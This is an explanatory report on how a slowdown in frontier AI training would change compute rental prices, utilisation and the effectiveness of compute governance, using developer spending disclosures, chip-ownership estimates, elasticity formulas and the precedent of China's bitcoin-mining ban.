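# How a slowdown in AI training would affect compute prices and compute governance

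## What are training slowdowns, compute prices and compute governance?

Companies build AI systems such as chatbots and coding agents by running very large calculations on specialised chips. The computing power this requires is called compute. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to render images. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work, and the term GPU is often used to include them.

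A training slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which developers train their most capable models, known as frontier models. A pause is a slowdown in which frontier training stops altogether. Compute governance is the use of rules on chips and data centres to observe, allocate or restrict AI development. Training is one of the largest uses of GPUs, so slowing it changes how many GPUs developers want to rent, how much owners can charge and how many new chips they order. Those orders affect the stock of chips that regulators have to work with. No long, industry-wide slowdown has happened yet, so much of the reasoning about its effects is based on how the chip market behaves in ordinary times.

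### What the chips do

A GPU performs many simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers measure the size of a training run in total operations (FLOP) and rent chips by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a model. The GPUs process an enormous amount of text and other data. At each step, they compute the model's prediction of the next piece of text, measure the error, and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce that error slightly. Thousands of GPUs share each step and must exchange results before the next one starts, so pretraining needs a tightly connected cluster, which runs for weeks or months.

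Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a task, such as a programming problem, many times. A person, another model or an automatic test scores the attempts, and the GPUs adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Much of the work is generating answers to score. Sastry, Heim and colleagues wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of compute as a policy tool, that such "enhancement" typically needs much less compute than pretraining. This is out of date, since frontier training now includes large runs of both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

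Research experiments are smaller runs that staff use to test an idea before committing to a large run. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips and models, OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other research, and a smaller share for final training runs.

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. One request uses very little compute next to a training run, but OpenAI has around a billion users, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute in 2025 was split about evenly between inference and research and development. Anthropic devotes a larger share to research and development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that serving paying customers accounted for no more than 27% of the company's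 $8.95 billion compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use accounted for 66% or more. Sastry and colleagues, by contrast, reported that inference took the majority of all AI compute, with estimates between 60% and 90%. Their figures are several years old and cover whole technology companies, including their search engines and voice assistants. A training slowdown would affect frontier developers, which use a much larger share of their compute for training and research.

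All four uses compete for the same chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and the article concluded that a pretraining run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have used around half of them for three months. That is 250,000 chips for 90 days, or 540 million GPU-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have taken about $1.1 billion of compute that OpenAI could not have used for inference or experiments. When a developer postpones such a run, those GPU-hours become available for the other uses.

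### Who owns the chips, and who rents them

Five very large technology companies, often called hyperscalers, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. They rent from the hyperscalers and from neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out GPUs, often bought with debt. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own huge amounts of compute, but they have to share it with the parent's other businesses. SpaceX, the parent of Elon Musk's AI developer SpaceXAI, rents some of its compute to Anthropic and Google, which compete with SpaceXAI.

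Customers rent compute on three kinds of terms, which have different prices. Spot capacity is usually the cheapest, but the owner can take it back at short notice, so it suits jobs that can stop and restart. On-demand capacity costs more per hour, but customers keep it for as long as they pay, with no further commitment. Reserved capacity comes with a contract of months or years, usually at a discount to the on-demand rate. Frontier developers normally reserve capacity because they need thousands of connected chips at once and on a known date. Glenn Lockwood's technical notes on CoreWeave describe one such contract, which guarantees the customer exclusive access to perhaps 95% of its reserved GPUs each month.

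Many reserved contracts are take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 GPUs for three years at $2 per GPU-hour, committing to about 26.3 million GPU-hours and $52.6 million. If it stops training for six weeks, it still owes about $2 million for the roughly one million GPU-hours in that period. It therefore has a strong incentive to give the chips to another team, or to sublet them if the contract allows. As a result, utilisation, the share of available GPU-hours in use, may hardly change.

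Anthropic, for example, told investors it expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six infrastructure partners, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of usage, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Its obligations to Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($31.4 billion), and for equipment related to the chip company Broadcom ($161.2 billion), add up to almost exactly 80% of the total. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* gives a later total for commitments running to 2045.

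How a slowdown would affect the market depends partly on compute contracts. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a "true-up" clause that requires Anthropic to pay the difference if its spending with Amazon through April 2036 falls below the $110 billion minimum. If the parties calculate the shortfall over the whole term, Anthropic could make up for a few weeks of low spending by buying more later, but after several years of low spending it would owe money for compute it never used. Anthropic's agreements with xAI cover up to $84.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity through 2029, but CNA reports that they are largely cancellable on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could return those chips within a quarter, and their owner would have to find another customer.

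Take-or-pay contracts provide most of a neocloud's protection against a sudden drop in demand. CoreWeave, for example, reported a revenue backlog of $66.8 billion at the end of 2025. Owners can therefore keep earning steady income under older contracts for some time after spot or on-demand rents fall.

### Five forms of slowdown

Rents settle roughly where the GPU-hours customers want equal the hours owners offer. A slowdown can change either amount. The table shows the initial effect on rents, before firms have had time to react.

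| Form of slowdown | Side of the market | First push on rents |
|---|---|---|
| One firm delays one run | Demand falls a little | Slightly down |
| Several firms agree on a pace | Demand falls | Down |
| A law limits run size or capability | Demand falls, mainly for large connected clusters | Down |
| A moratorium stops new data centres | Supply of working capacity stops growing | Up |
| A rule limits chip production | Supply of new chips falls | Up |

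The mildest kind of slowdown is a delay at one firm. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks while continuing smaller-scale research. Such a firm keeps its chips and contracts, and may not return any compute to the market. An agreement among several firms frees more compute at once, so their own inference and research are less likely to use it all. Firms outside the agreement could rent the rest.

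A legal limit on the size of training runs is usually a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or prohibition applies. A limit on capability would instead stop a developer whose model can do certain dangerous things, however much compute was used to train it. Under either limit, demand for compute may fall by less than the forbidden runs would have used, because developers can spend the same budget on more runs below the limit or on inference.

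Limits on supply, such as a moratorium on data centres, hold back capacity for every AI user, including those who never train anything. GPUs are useless without power and a building. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, one analyst distinguishes the capacity a developer has contracted from the capacity that is powered, permitted and online. A moratorium would tend to raise the rent on working GPUs. The price of new chips could well fall at the same time, because buyers would have nowhere to install them.

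Sastry and colleagues consider a quota on the amount of AI compute that chipmakers may produce each year. They expect it to raise compute prices and hurt users who already struggle to afford chips. A quota alone would also give a government no control over who gets the chips, except by pricing some buyers out. Its effects would be slow to reverse, because chipmakers would have less reason to invest in factories, so output might not recover for several years after the quota ended. Chips already in data centres would keep running under the quota.

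A slowdown can therefore raise or lower the price of compute, depending on what is slowed. A training pause combined with a data-centre moratorium would reduce demand and restrict supply, so rents could rise or fall depending on which effect was larger.

### Why compute attracts regulators

AI development also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of these, for four reasons.

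Compute is detectable because a frontier cluster holds tens of thousands of chips in buildings with heavy cooling and power equipment. According to the paper, published in 2024, AI supercomputers drew up to dozens of megawatts. OpenAI's whole fleet had reached about 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to a company disclosure cited by Epoch AI. However, an observer who finds a data centre does not know what its chips are computing, and many data centres mix AI with other work.

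Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off a user. A chip busy with one job also cannot do another at the same time. Published algorithms and data are not excludable, because anyone can copy them at almost no cost.

It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, and from there the size of a possible training run is a matter of multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × running time

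If 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, run at 40% of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Compute can be measured with much more confidence than the talent of a research team.

Lastly, chips come from a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design when the paper appeared, though this figure somewhat overstates the concentration because it leaves out chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share, or nearly a fifth of the total, comes from its own TPUs. Concentration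 also makes supply slow to expand. The stock of chips is close to fixed in the short run, so a change in demand mostly affects rental prices and utilisation.

The paper groups the uses of compute governance under visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is developing what, and an international registry that records each transfer of an advanced chip would help with this. Allocation means changing who gets compute and when. For example, governments could buy up new chips for a "compute reserve" and release them faster or slower depending on how serious the risks seemed. Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations. For instance, chips could be built to exchange data quickly only with a fixed number of others, which would make it hard to assemble them into a cluster for a forbidden training run. The paper calls such technical enforcement highly speculative,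 and its authors disagree about which of the measures would be desirable. Some compute governance already exists, most visibly US export controls on advanced chips.

Several later proposals tie these tools directly to a slowdown. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which depends on tracing chips from manufacturing equipment to end user. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such a regime can be trusted only if governments account for nearly all AI chips and verify that the chips are not being used for dangerous development. This is difficult, and becomes more so as the number of chips grows.

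Two papers also question the assumptions behind compute governance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the main policy instruments assume hardware controls are technically feasible without showing that they are. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing instruments were designed around training, as a long, expensive computation done in a few places, and typically assume nothing about inference. This second objection matters more during a slowdown, when developers are likely to move chips from training to inference.

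### From training demand to control

In a demand-side slowdown, developers who train less want fewer GPU-hours, or want the same hours for other work. If other work does not replace the lost training demand, spot and on-demand rents fall first, and reserved rents follow as contracts come up for renewal. Lower rents make new data centres less profitable, so owners order fewer chips, unless they expect training to resume and build ahead of it. Those orders determine how many chips exist a few years later and who holds them, which affects how well controls work. Withholding chips from a developer, for example, achieves little if another owner has spare ones to rent. A moratorium or a production limit affects the stock of working chips first, and rents change as a result.

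## How much computing power would a slowdown free, and who would use it?

How much compute a slowdown frees depends first on how developers divide their chips between kinds of work. The final training run, which produces the version of a model that customers use, takes a small part of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes only about $500 million of the $5 billion to final runs. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

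Those figures are dated and somewhat unreliable. They come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also leave out the inference that Microsoft ran for its own products using OpenAI's models. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's total cloud spending at $16.3 billion. Research and development therefore took roughly 55% of that spending, down from almost three quarters in 2024.

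Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Experiments tend to waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending.

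The newest figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. Serving customers accounted for 27% of the $8.95 billion total. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* and Tom's Hardware both give the 27% share, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* confirm the total. The other 73% did not all go to training. It also covered the staff's own use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and up to $640 million for free access to Claude.

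### The share of the market a slowdown frees

A simple accounting formula turns these splits into an effect on the market:

freed share of the market = (slowed firms' share of all AI compute) × (share they devote to the slowed activity) × (1 − share they reuse themselves whatever the price)

Reuse "whatever the price" means work the firm would move onto the chips even if rents did not change, such as serving customers it has been turning away. The formula leaves out extra use that appears only because rents have fallen, since that is a response to the price. Reuse also counts only if it increases the firm's total use of compute. If a developer moves its inference onto idle training chips and stops renting other chips for it, those other chips return to the market, so the slowdown has still freed compute.

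Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, a total of 6.13 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide, assuming chips start running three months after they are sold. By these estimates, Anthropic used 7.4% of the world's AI compute and all five developers used 38%.

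The share of compute used by the slowed activity changes over time. A final training run may use little of a year's compute but still occupy a large part of the fleet while it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s from about May to September 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the start of that year to 386,000 at the end. It probably had around 200,000 in the middle, which would mean the run took between a fifth and a half of the fleet. A run that takes a quarter of a fleet for a third of a year uses about 8% of the year's compute, close to the 7% that OpenAI's spending figures imply.

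The table applies the formula to one delayed run and to three versions of an industry-wide halt. The share of the fleet used by large training runs in progress, a quarter, is an assumption. The 5% figure for final runs is an average over a year, based on the assumptions that research and development uses half of all compute and that final runs use a tenth of that half.

| Slowdown | Firms' share of AI compute | Share on slowed activity | Freed if firms reuse none | Freed if they reuse half | Freed if they reuse 80% |
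|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays one pretraining run, during the delay | 7.4% | 25% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| All five stop final runs, averaged over a year | 38% | 5% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| All five stop large runs in progress | 38% | 25% | 9.6% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| All five stop all research and development | 38% | 50% | 19% | 9.6% | 3.8% |

Anthropic's six-week delay shows how small one firm's effect can be. A quarter of its end-2025 fleet is about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic reused 80% of them, about 60,000 would reach the market, or some 60 million GPU-hours over the six weeks. The delay would also postpone demand rather than remove it, since Anthropic would want those chips back when the training starts, which Világgazdaság reports will be in January.

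An industry-wide halt would have a much larger effect, but how large depends on what the rules forbid. Stopping all research and development would free ten times as much computing power as stopping only final training runs. The effect also depends on how many chips are estimated to be working worldwide. If chips take two quarters to become operational, that estimate falls to about 12 million and the five developers' share rises to roughly half. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow faster than the rest of the industry in 2026, which would raise the share further. If the five developers' combined share were 50%, the figures for an industry-wide halt would all be about 30% higher.

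### What the slowed firms would do with the chips

The reuse term is the hardest to estimate because developers do not publish how many customers they turn away, but there are good reasons to set it high for 2026. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because the company lacked server capacity. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, says customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available.

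The company also has a strong financial reason to keep freed chips for its own customers. In the first half of 2026 it earned $16.29 billion in revenue on $2.38 billion of serving costs, or almost $7 for each dollar spent on serving. To beat that, a sublease would have to bring in far more than the chips cost to rent. But the $7 is an average, and the next customer may pay less than existing ones or be a free user.

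A developer can add only so much inference quickly. If Anthropic had moved a quarter of its compute from training to paying customers, it would have roughly doubled its serving capacity. Moving all of the $5.93 billion or more that went to training, research and internal use would have multiplied capacity by about 3.5. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in a year, so customers might well have filled that much capacity eventually, but they could hardly have done so in the first few weeks of a halt. The reuse share is therefore likely to be higher for one delayed run than for a full stop, and to rise the longer a stop lasts.

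Some training clusters can switch to inference easily. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported that most chips in Project Rainier, a set of data centres Amazon built for Anthropic, ran inference, while Anthropic used some for training in the evenings and paused those runs during the day. Reinforcement learning clusters should also convert well, since much of their work is already generating answers.

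Other clusters are less suited to inference. Chips must read the model's weights from memory to produce each piece of text, so inference often depends on how much memory a chip has and how fast it can read it. Pretraining handles many pieces of text at once and depends more on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI notes that, for this reason, its H100-equivalents are most accurate for training. Two clusters with the same H100-equivalent rating can serve very different numbers of customers.

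The best candidates for conversion to inference are recent chips with plenty of memory, connected in groups large enough to hold the whole model. Older chips with little memory need larger groups to run the same model. A developer also cannot use an unfamiliar type of chip until its engineers adapt their software. Distance from users adds a delay that a person chatting with a model may notice, but it matters little for a coding task that runs for an hour. Inference customers gain little from the costly network that links thousands of chips for pretraining, so they have no reason to pay extra for it.

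Experiments could also use some of the freed compute. A developer that delays a large run but continues smaller-scale research, as Anthropic did, can give its researchers more chips the same day. Chips spend more time idle during experiments than during pretraining, so they can appear fully booked while doing less arithmetic. If a slowdown covers only large runs, experiments may well take more of the freed compute than any outside customer.

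Safety research would benefit as well. Tests for dangerous behaviour and studies of how a model arrives at its answers mostly involve running existing models, so they can use almost any cluster that suits inference. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending doesn't list this work separately. Suppose it takes 5% of a developer's fleet. Doubling it would absorb a fifth of the chips freed by stopping a training run that had used a quarter of the fleet. The number of researchers with experiments ready to run would probably limit this work more than the number of chips.

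### Renting the chips to someone else

Chips that a developer cannot use may go to another firm, including a direct competitor. The clearest example so far is SpaceX, which in 2026 rented Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2. The year before, SpaceX's AI business had used less than half of the available capacity at Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, according to TechRadar's *Sell compute because we can’t compete*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times.

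Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which is expected in December 2026, according to the prospectus. That is about twice Anthropic's average monthly bill for all its compute in the first half of the year. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, subject to delivery, according to a SpaceX regulatory filing cited in IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. That comes to about $30 billion over 33 months. The New York Times reported a lower figure for Google, around $800 million a month.

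Google's agreement, like Anthropic's, allows cancellation with 90 days' notice. Tom's Hardware reports that neither side can cancel Anthropic's agreement during its initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either side could give notice. If a slowdown bound Anthropic but not SpaceX, SpaceX could take back the chips and use the same buildings to train its own model, Grok.

SpaceX leased out computing power because it had built more than it was using and found that renting paid better, not because it wanted to slow AI development. It is still expanding Colossus 2. Even so, the leases show that a very large training cluster can move from one frontier developer to another within months. They also show how the formula can give too low an estimate. If a slowdown persuades a developer with idle chips to rent out its whole cluster, the market receives those chips as well as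 the ones the training run was using.

Smaller firms resell compute too. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen AI start-ups quietly trying to offload servers. This is gossip from people who buy and sell GPU capacity, so it is weak evidence of how much is being resold, but it fits an older pattern. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, told The Information that start-ups in an earlier shortage signed contracts for three or four years without knowing whether they would survive that long. A firm with a take-or-pay contract must pay for servers even if it doesn't use them, so subletting them at any price recovers some of the money.

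Resale makes freed compute harder to track. A handful of frontier developers could agree to leave their chips idle or use them only for inference, but that agreement would not cover hundreds of start-ups working through brokers. A broker may not know what the next customer intends to run.

### Leakage and coverage

Leakage is compute freed by a slowdown that ends up in frontier training the slowdown doesn't cover. Most freed compute will instead go to inference, small experiments or firms that never train frontier models. How much leaks depends on the slowdown's coverage, which is the share of frontier developers' compute that belongs to participating firms.

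The five developers have 38% of the world's compute. Suppose the participating firms stop work that used a quarter of their chips and reuse half of those chips themselves, while the other half goes to all remaining users in proportion to the compute they already have.

| Coverage | Compute freed, as a share of the world's | Share of the world's compute reaching frontier developers outside | Growth in each outside developer's compute |
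|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 6.6% |

As the agreement covers more developers, the total freed compute that reaches those outside it rises and then falls, because the agreement frees more compute but leaves fewer frontier developers to take it. At full coverage the total is zero, unless a new developer starts frontier training. Each remaining outsider's gain keeps rising, so the last holdout gains the most from staying out, though even in this example it gets only 6.6% more compute.

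Only part of that extra compute is strictly leakage, because the outside developers would use some of it for inference. If they used a quarter of it for large training runs, leakage at 50% coverage would be about 0.14% of the world's compute.

The assumption that freed chips would spread evenly is optimistic. Frontier developers have been growing faster than other users and can outbid most of them. Both of SpaceX's reported tenants were frontier developers. If a single outsider rented everything freed at 90% coverage, it would gain compute equal to 4.3% of the world's total. An outsider that began with the remaining 3.8% would more than double its compute. It would need money, power contracts and engineers on a similar scale, so this is more an upper limit than a forecast. Export rules would also keep some foreign developers from renting or buying the chips.

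Once a developer's contract ends, the hyperscaler that owns the chips can rent them to anyone it likes. Google could pause training at DeepMind and rent the same chips out through its cloud business, which already gets about half of the company's machine-learning compute. A slowdown that binds developers but not chip owners would leave them free to do this.

### China's ban on bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for computing work moving away from a ban. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve puzzles, and the winner of each round receives new coins. In May and June 2021, the Chinese authorities ordered miners to shut down. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where mining takes place using data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. It put China's share of the world's mining power at about 44% in May 2021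 and zero in July.

The United States' share rose from about 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. These figures make the move look faster than it was, because China had 46% in April, and once its share fell to zero the American share would have risen to about 31% even if no machine had moved. The network's total computing power is a better measure. It fell by 38% in June, recovered partly over the summer and returned to its old level around the end of the year. Relocated and newly built machines therefore took about six months to replace the computing power China had shut down.

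Some of the mining never left China. By January 2022, the Cambridge data showed China with about a fifth of the world's mining again, second only to the United States. The centre concluded that many miners had carried on in secret, using foreign internet connections to disguise their location. Its figure of zero for July was therefore probably too low and overstated how much mining had moved abroad.

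AI chips differ from mining machines in two ways that affect leakage. A mining machine can only mine, so Chinese owners had to move their machines, hide them or lose their value. A GPU that stops training can serve customers the next day without being moved, so far more of the freed compute should stay in the country. Bitcoin also issues coins at a set rate however many machines take part, so when Chinese miners left, the remaining machines automatically earned more. AI training has no such rule, and outside developers gain only if they can rent the freed chips and put them to good use.

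Cryptocurrency miners had to ship their machines abroad and find new buildings with cheap power, which took months. An AI developer can rent a distant cluster over the internet without moving any chips, so compute could change hands in weeks, as long as the new tenant wants that kind of cluster. Secret use would be harder to sustain than secret mining, because a miner can earn coins with a few machines in a warehouse, while a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips in one or a few places for weeks at a time.

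## How would rental prices and utilisation respond?

When AI developers use fewer GPU-hours for training, rents have to fall until other customers take most of the freed hours. Owners have little reason to withdraw the chips. They have already paid for the GPU, the building and the power connection, so switching a GPU off saves only electricity and some upkeep, and renting it out at almost any price is better than leaving it idle. They also can't add many chips quickly when rents rise. *Usage Patterns and the Economics of the Public Cloud* (Kilcioglu, Rao and colleagues, 2017) treats data-centre supply as fixed in the short run and concludes that cloud companies need prices that move with demand.

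### A formula for the price

Economists describe these responses with elasticities. The demand elasticity, e, is the percentage by which the GPU-hours customers want rise when rents fall by 1%. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which the hours owners offer fall when rents fall by 1%. Let P be the new rent divided by the old one. If both elasticities are constant, customers want hours in proportion to P<sup>−e</sup> and owners offer them in proportion to P<sup>s</sup>. A slowdown that removes a share d of demand at every price brings the market back into balance when

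(1 − d) × P<sup>−e</sup> = P<sup>s</sup>

Solving for P gives

new price ÷ old price = (1 − d)<sup>1/(e + s)</sup>

The table shows two hypothetical cases, a 6% and a 20% loss of demand. Demand would fall by roughly 6% if five developers with half the world's AI compute stopped their large training runs and reused half of the chips. It would fall by close to 20% if the five held 38% of the world's compute, stopped all their research and development, and reused none of the chips.

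| | Small loss | Large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost (d) | 6% | 20% |
| Demand elasticity (e) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Supply elasticity (s) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fall in rent | 5.5% | 31% |
| Fall in GPU-hours used | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Fall in owners' rental income | 6% | 34% |

A GPU that rented for $2 an hour would rent for $1.89 after the small loss of demand and $1.38 after the large one. Once prices have adjusted, nearly all the chips are in use again in both cases, but their owners earn less. If owners refused to cut rents at all, a 20% loss of demand would leave 20% of the previously rented hours idle.

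Customers who arrive because rents have fallen are already counted in e, so only reuse that would happen at the old rent belongs in d. In the large case, use ends up only 3.7% lower, because lower rents attract customers who replace most of the lost demand. An analyst who mistakenly put that 3.7% into the formula as the loss of demand would predict a 6% fall in rents instead of 31%.

Demand for compute is also growing, which can hide a small loss. If demand at a given rent triples every year, it makes up a 6% loss in about three weeks and a 20% loss in about eleven. Tripling is an assumption, though not a wild one. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, counted a threefold rise in weekly use over just 27 weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many AI models. (One growing platform may not represent the whole market,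 and its figures count text rather than compute.)

Rents recover that fast only if no new chips arrive. If the stock of chips doubles in the year that demand triples, the same two recoveries take about eight weeks and six and a half months. If the stock grows as fast as demand, rents stay lower than they would have been without the slowdown for as long as it lasts. Training also accounts for part of the growth in demand, so a long halt would slow the recovery as well as lower its starting point.

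### How strongly demand responds

The published estimates cover AI tokens and ordinary cloud computers rather than rented GPUs. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write, and most developers charge for them by the million.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used OpenRouter data on open models, which several companies can host at different prices. Because the model is identical at every host, price differences between hosts are unlikely to reflect differences in its quality. They compared each host's daily token sales with its price and found that a 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens sold. Without controls for differences between models, the estimate halved to 0.55%, because better models tend to cost more and still sell well.

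An elasticity just above one for a single host implies a smaller one for the whole market, because much of the business a host gains by cutting its price comes from customers leaving other hosts. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so customers don't decide all of the response to price. For these reasons, Demirer and colleagues doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run. They think the response could be larger over years, because firms take time to decide how to use AI.

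Discounts on OpenRouter show how much users can switch between developers. OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and of Luna 13.8-fold, and most of the market share they gained came from other developers.

In a student thesis, Lisk grouped each company's models into tiers and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78. The estimate depends on the assumed size of the market outside OpenRouter, and rises to 1.10 if that market is assumed to be smaller.

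*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) lists three earlier estimates for ordinary cloud computing, ranging from about 0.5 to 1.2. The highest uses data from 2013, when renting computers from Amazon was still fairly new. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a study of future power use, assumes a range of 0.2 to 0.7 for AI computing, on the grounds that compute costs are small compared with the value of AI services.

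| Source | Market | Demand elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Tokens from one host of an open model | 1.08 to 1.11 |
| Lisk | Tokens from one tier of a company's models | 0.78 to 1.10 |
| Estimates listed by Hull and Sattath | Amazon cloud computers, 2013 | 1.2 |
| Estimates listed by Hull and Sattath | Groups of cloud computers, more recent | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| Estimates listed by Hull and Sattath | Spot and on-demand cloud computers | About 0.5 |
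| *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* | AI computing (assumed) | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The price elasticity of demand for tokens is a poor guide to the elasticity of demand for rented GPUs, because rent is only part of what customers pay for a token. Anthropic's serving costs were about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that were GPU rent, a 30% fall in rents would let Anthropic cut its prices by only about 4.5% without earning less per token. If the elasticity for tokens is 1.1, customers would then buy about 5% more tokens, so the elasticity of Anthropic's demand for GPU-hours would be about 0.16. For a company that hosts open models at close to cost, it would be much nearer to 1.1.

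Research demand for compute may respond more strongly. A laboratory with a fixed compute budget and plenty of experiments waiting will spend the same amount whatever the rent, so its demand has an elasticity of one. If rents fall by 31%, it can rent 45% more GPU-hours.

The mix of customers also affects how far prices move. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that independent developers are very sensitive to price, while firms that have built AI into their products are much less so. As these firms account for more of the market, overall demand should become less elastic and prices should swing further after a shock. This argument is based on the types of customer and has no measurements to support it.

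Recent spending data point weakly towards an elasticity below one. According to Ramp, a corporate spending platform, the average price American businesses pay per million tokens fell by 41% between March and early September (Fortune, 2026). The top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, whereas spending should have risen as prices fell if demand were elastic. However, some of the price fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, and one month is a short time to judge by.

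A demand elasticity between 0.2 and 1 therefore seems reasonable for the first few months of a slowdown. The range is wide enough to change the answer completely, as the formula shows when s is 0.1:

| Demand lost | Fall in rent if e = 0.2 | Fall in rent if e = 0.5 | Fall in rent if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 3% | 2% |
| 6% | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 20% | 52% | 31% | 18% |

### Which prices move first

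The formula describes a single rent, but customers pay many different ones. Spot prices should fall first, because owners can change them and customers can leave at any time. But they may fall slowly at the largest cloud companies, which have often kept spot prices at a fixed minimum or adjusted them gradually. Prices for new on-demand and reserved capacity should fall next, as sales staff compete for fewer customers. Customers with existing contracts keep paying their old rents until renewal.

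The average rent can take years to adjust to a fall in prices, because existing contracts keep their old rents until they are renewed. Suppose an owner has let all its chips on three-year contracts that expire evenly, one thirty-sixth of them each month. If rents on new contracts drop by 31% and stay there, the owner's average rent will be only about 5% lower after six months. Investors would see little sign of the slowdown in the owner's revenue, even though start-ups renting GPUs for the first time would already be paying the lower rents.

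Much of the capacity never reaches the open market. Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reports Cast AI's finding that large cloud companies buy GPUs up to three years in advance and sell the capacity before building it. Bergemann and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services*, model such contracts, in which customers commit with only a rough idea of their future demand. Some customers will commit to too much.

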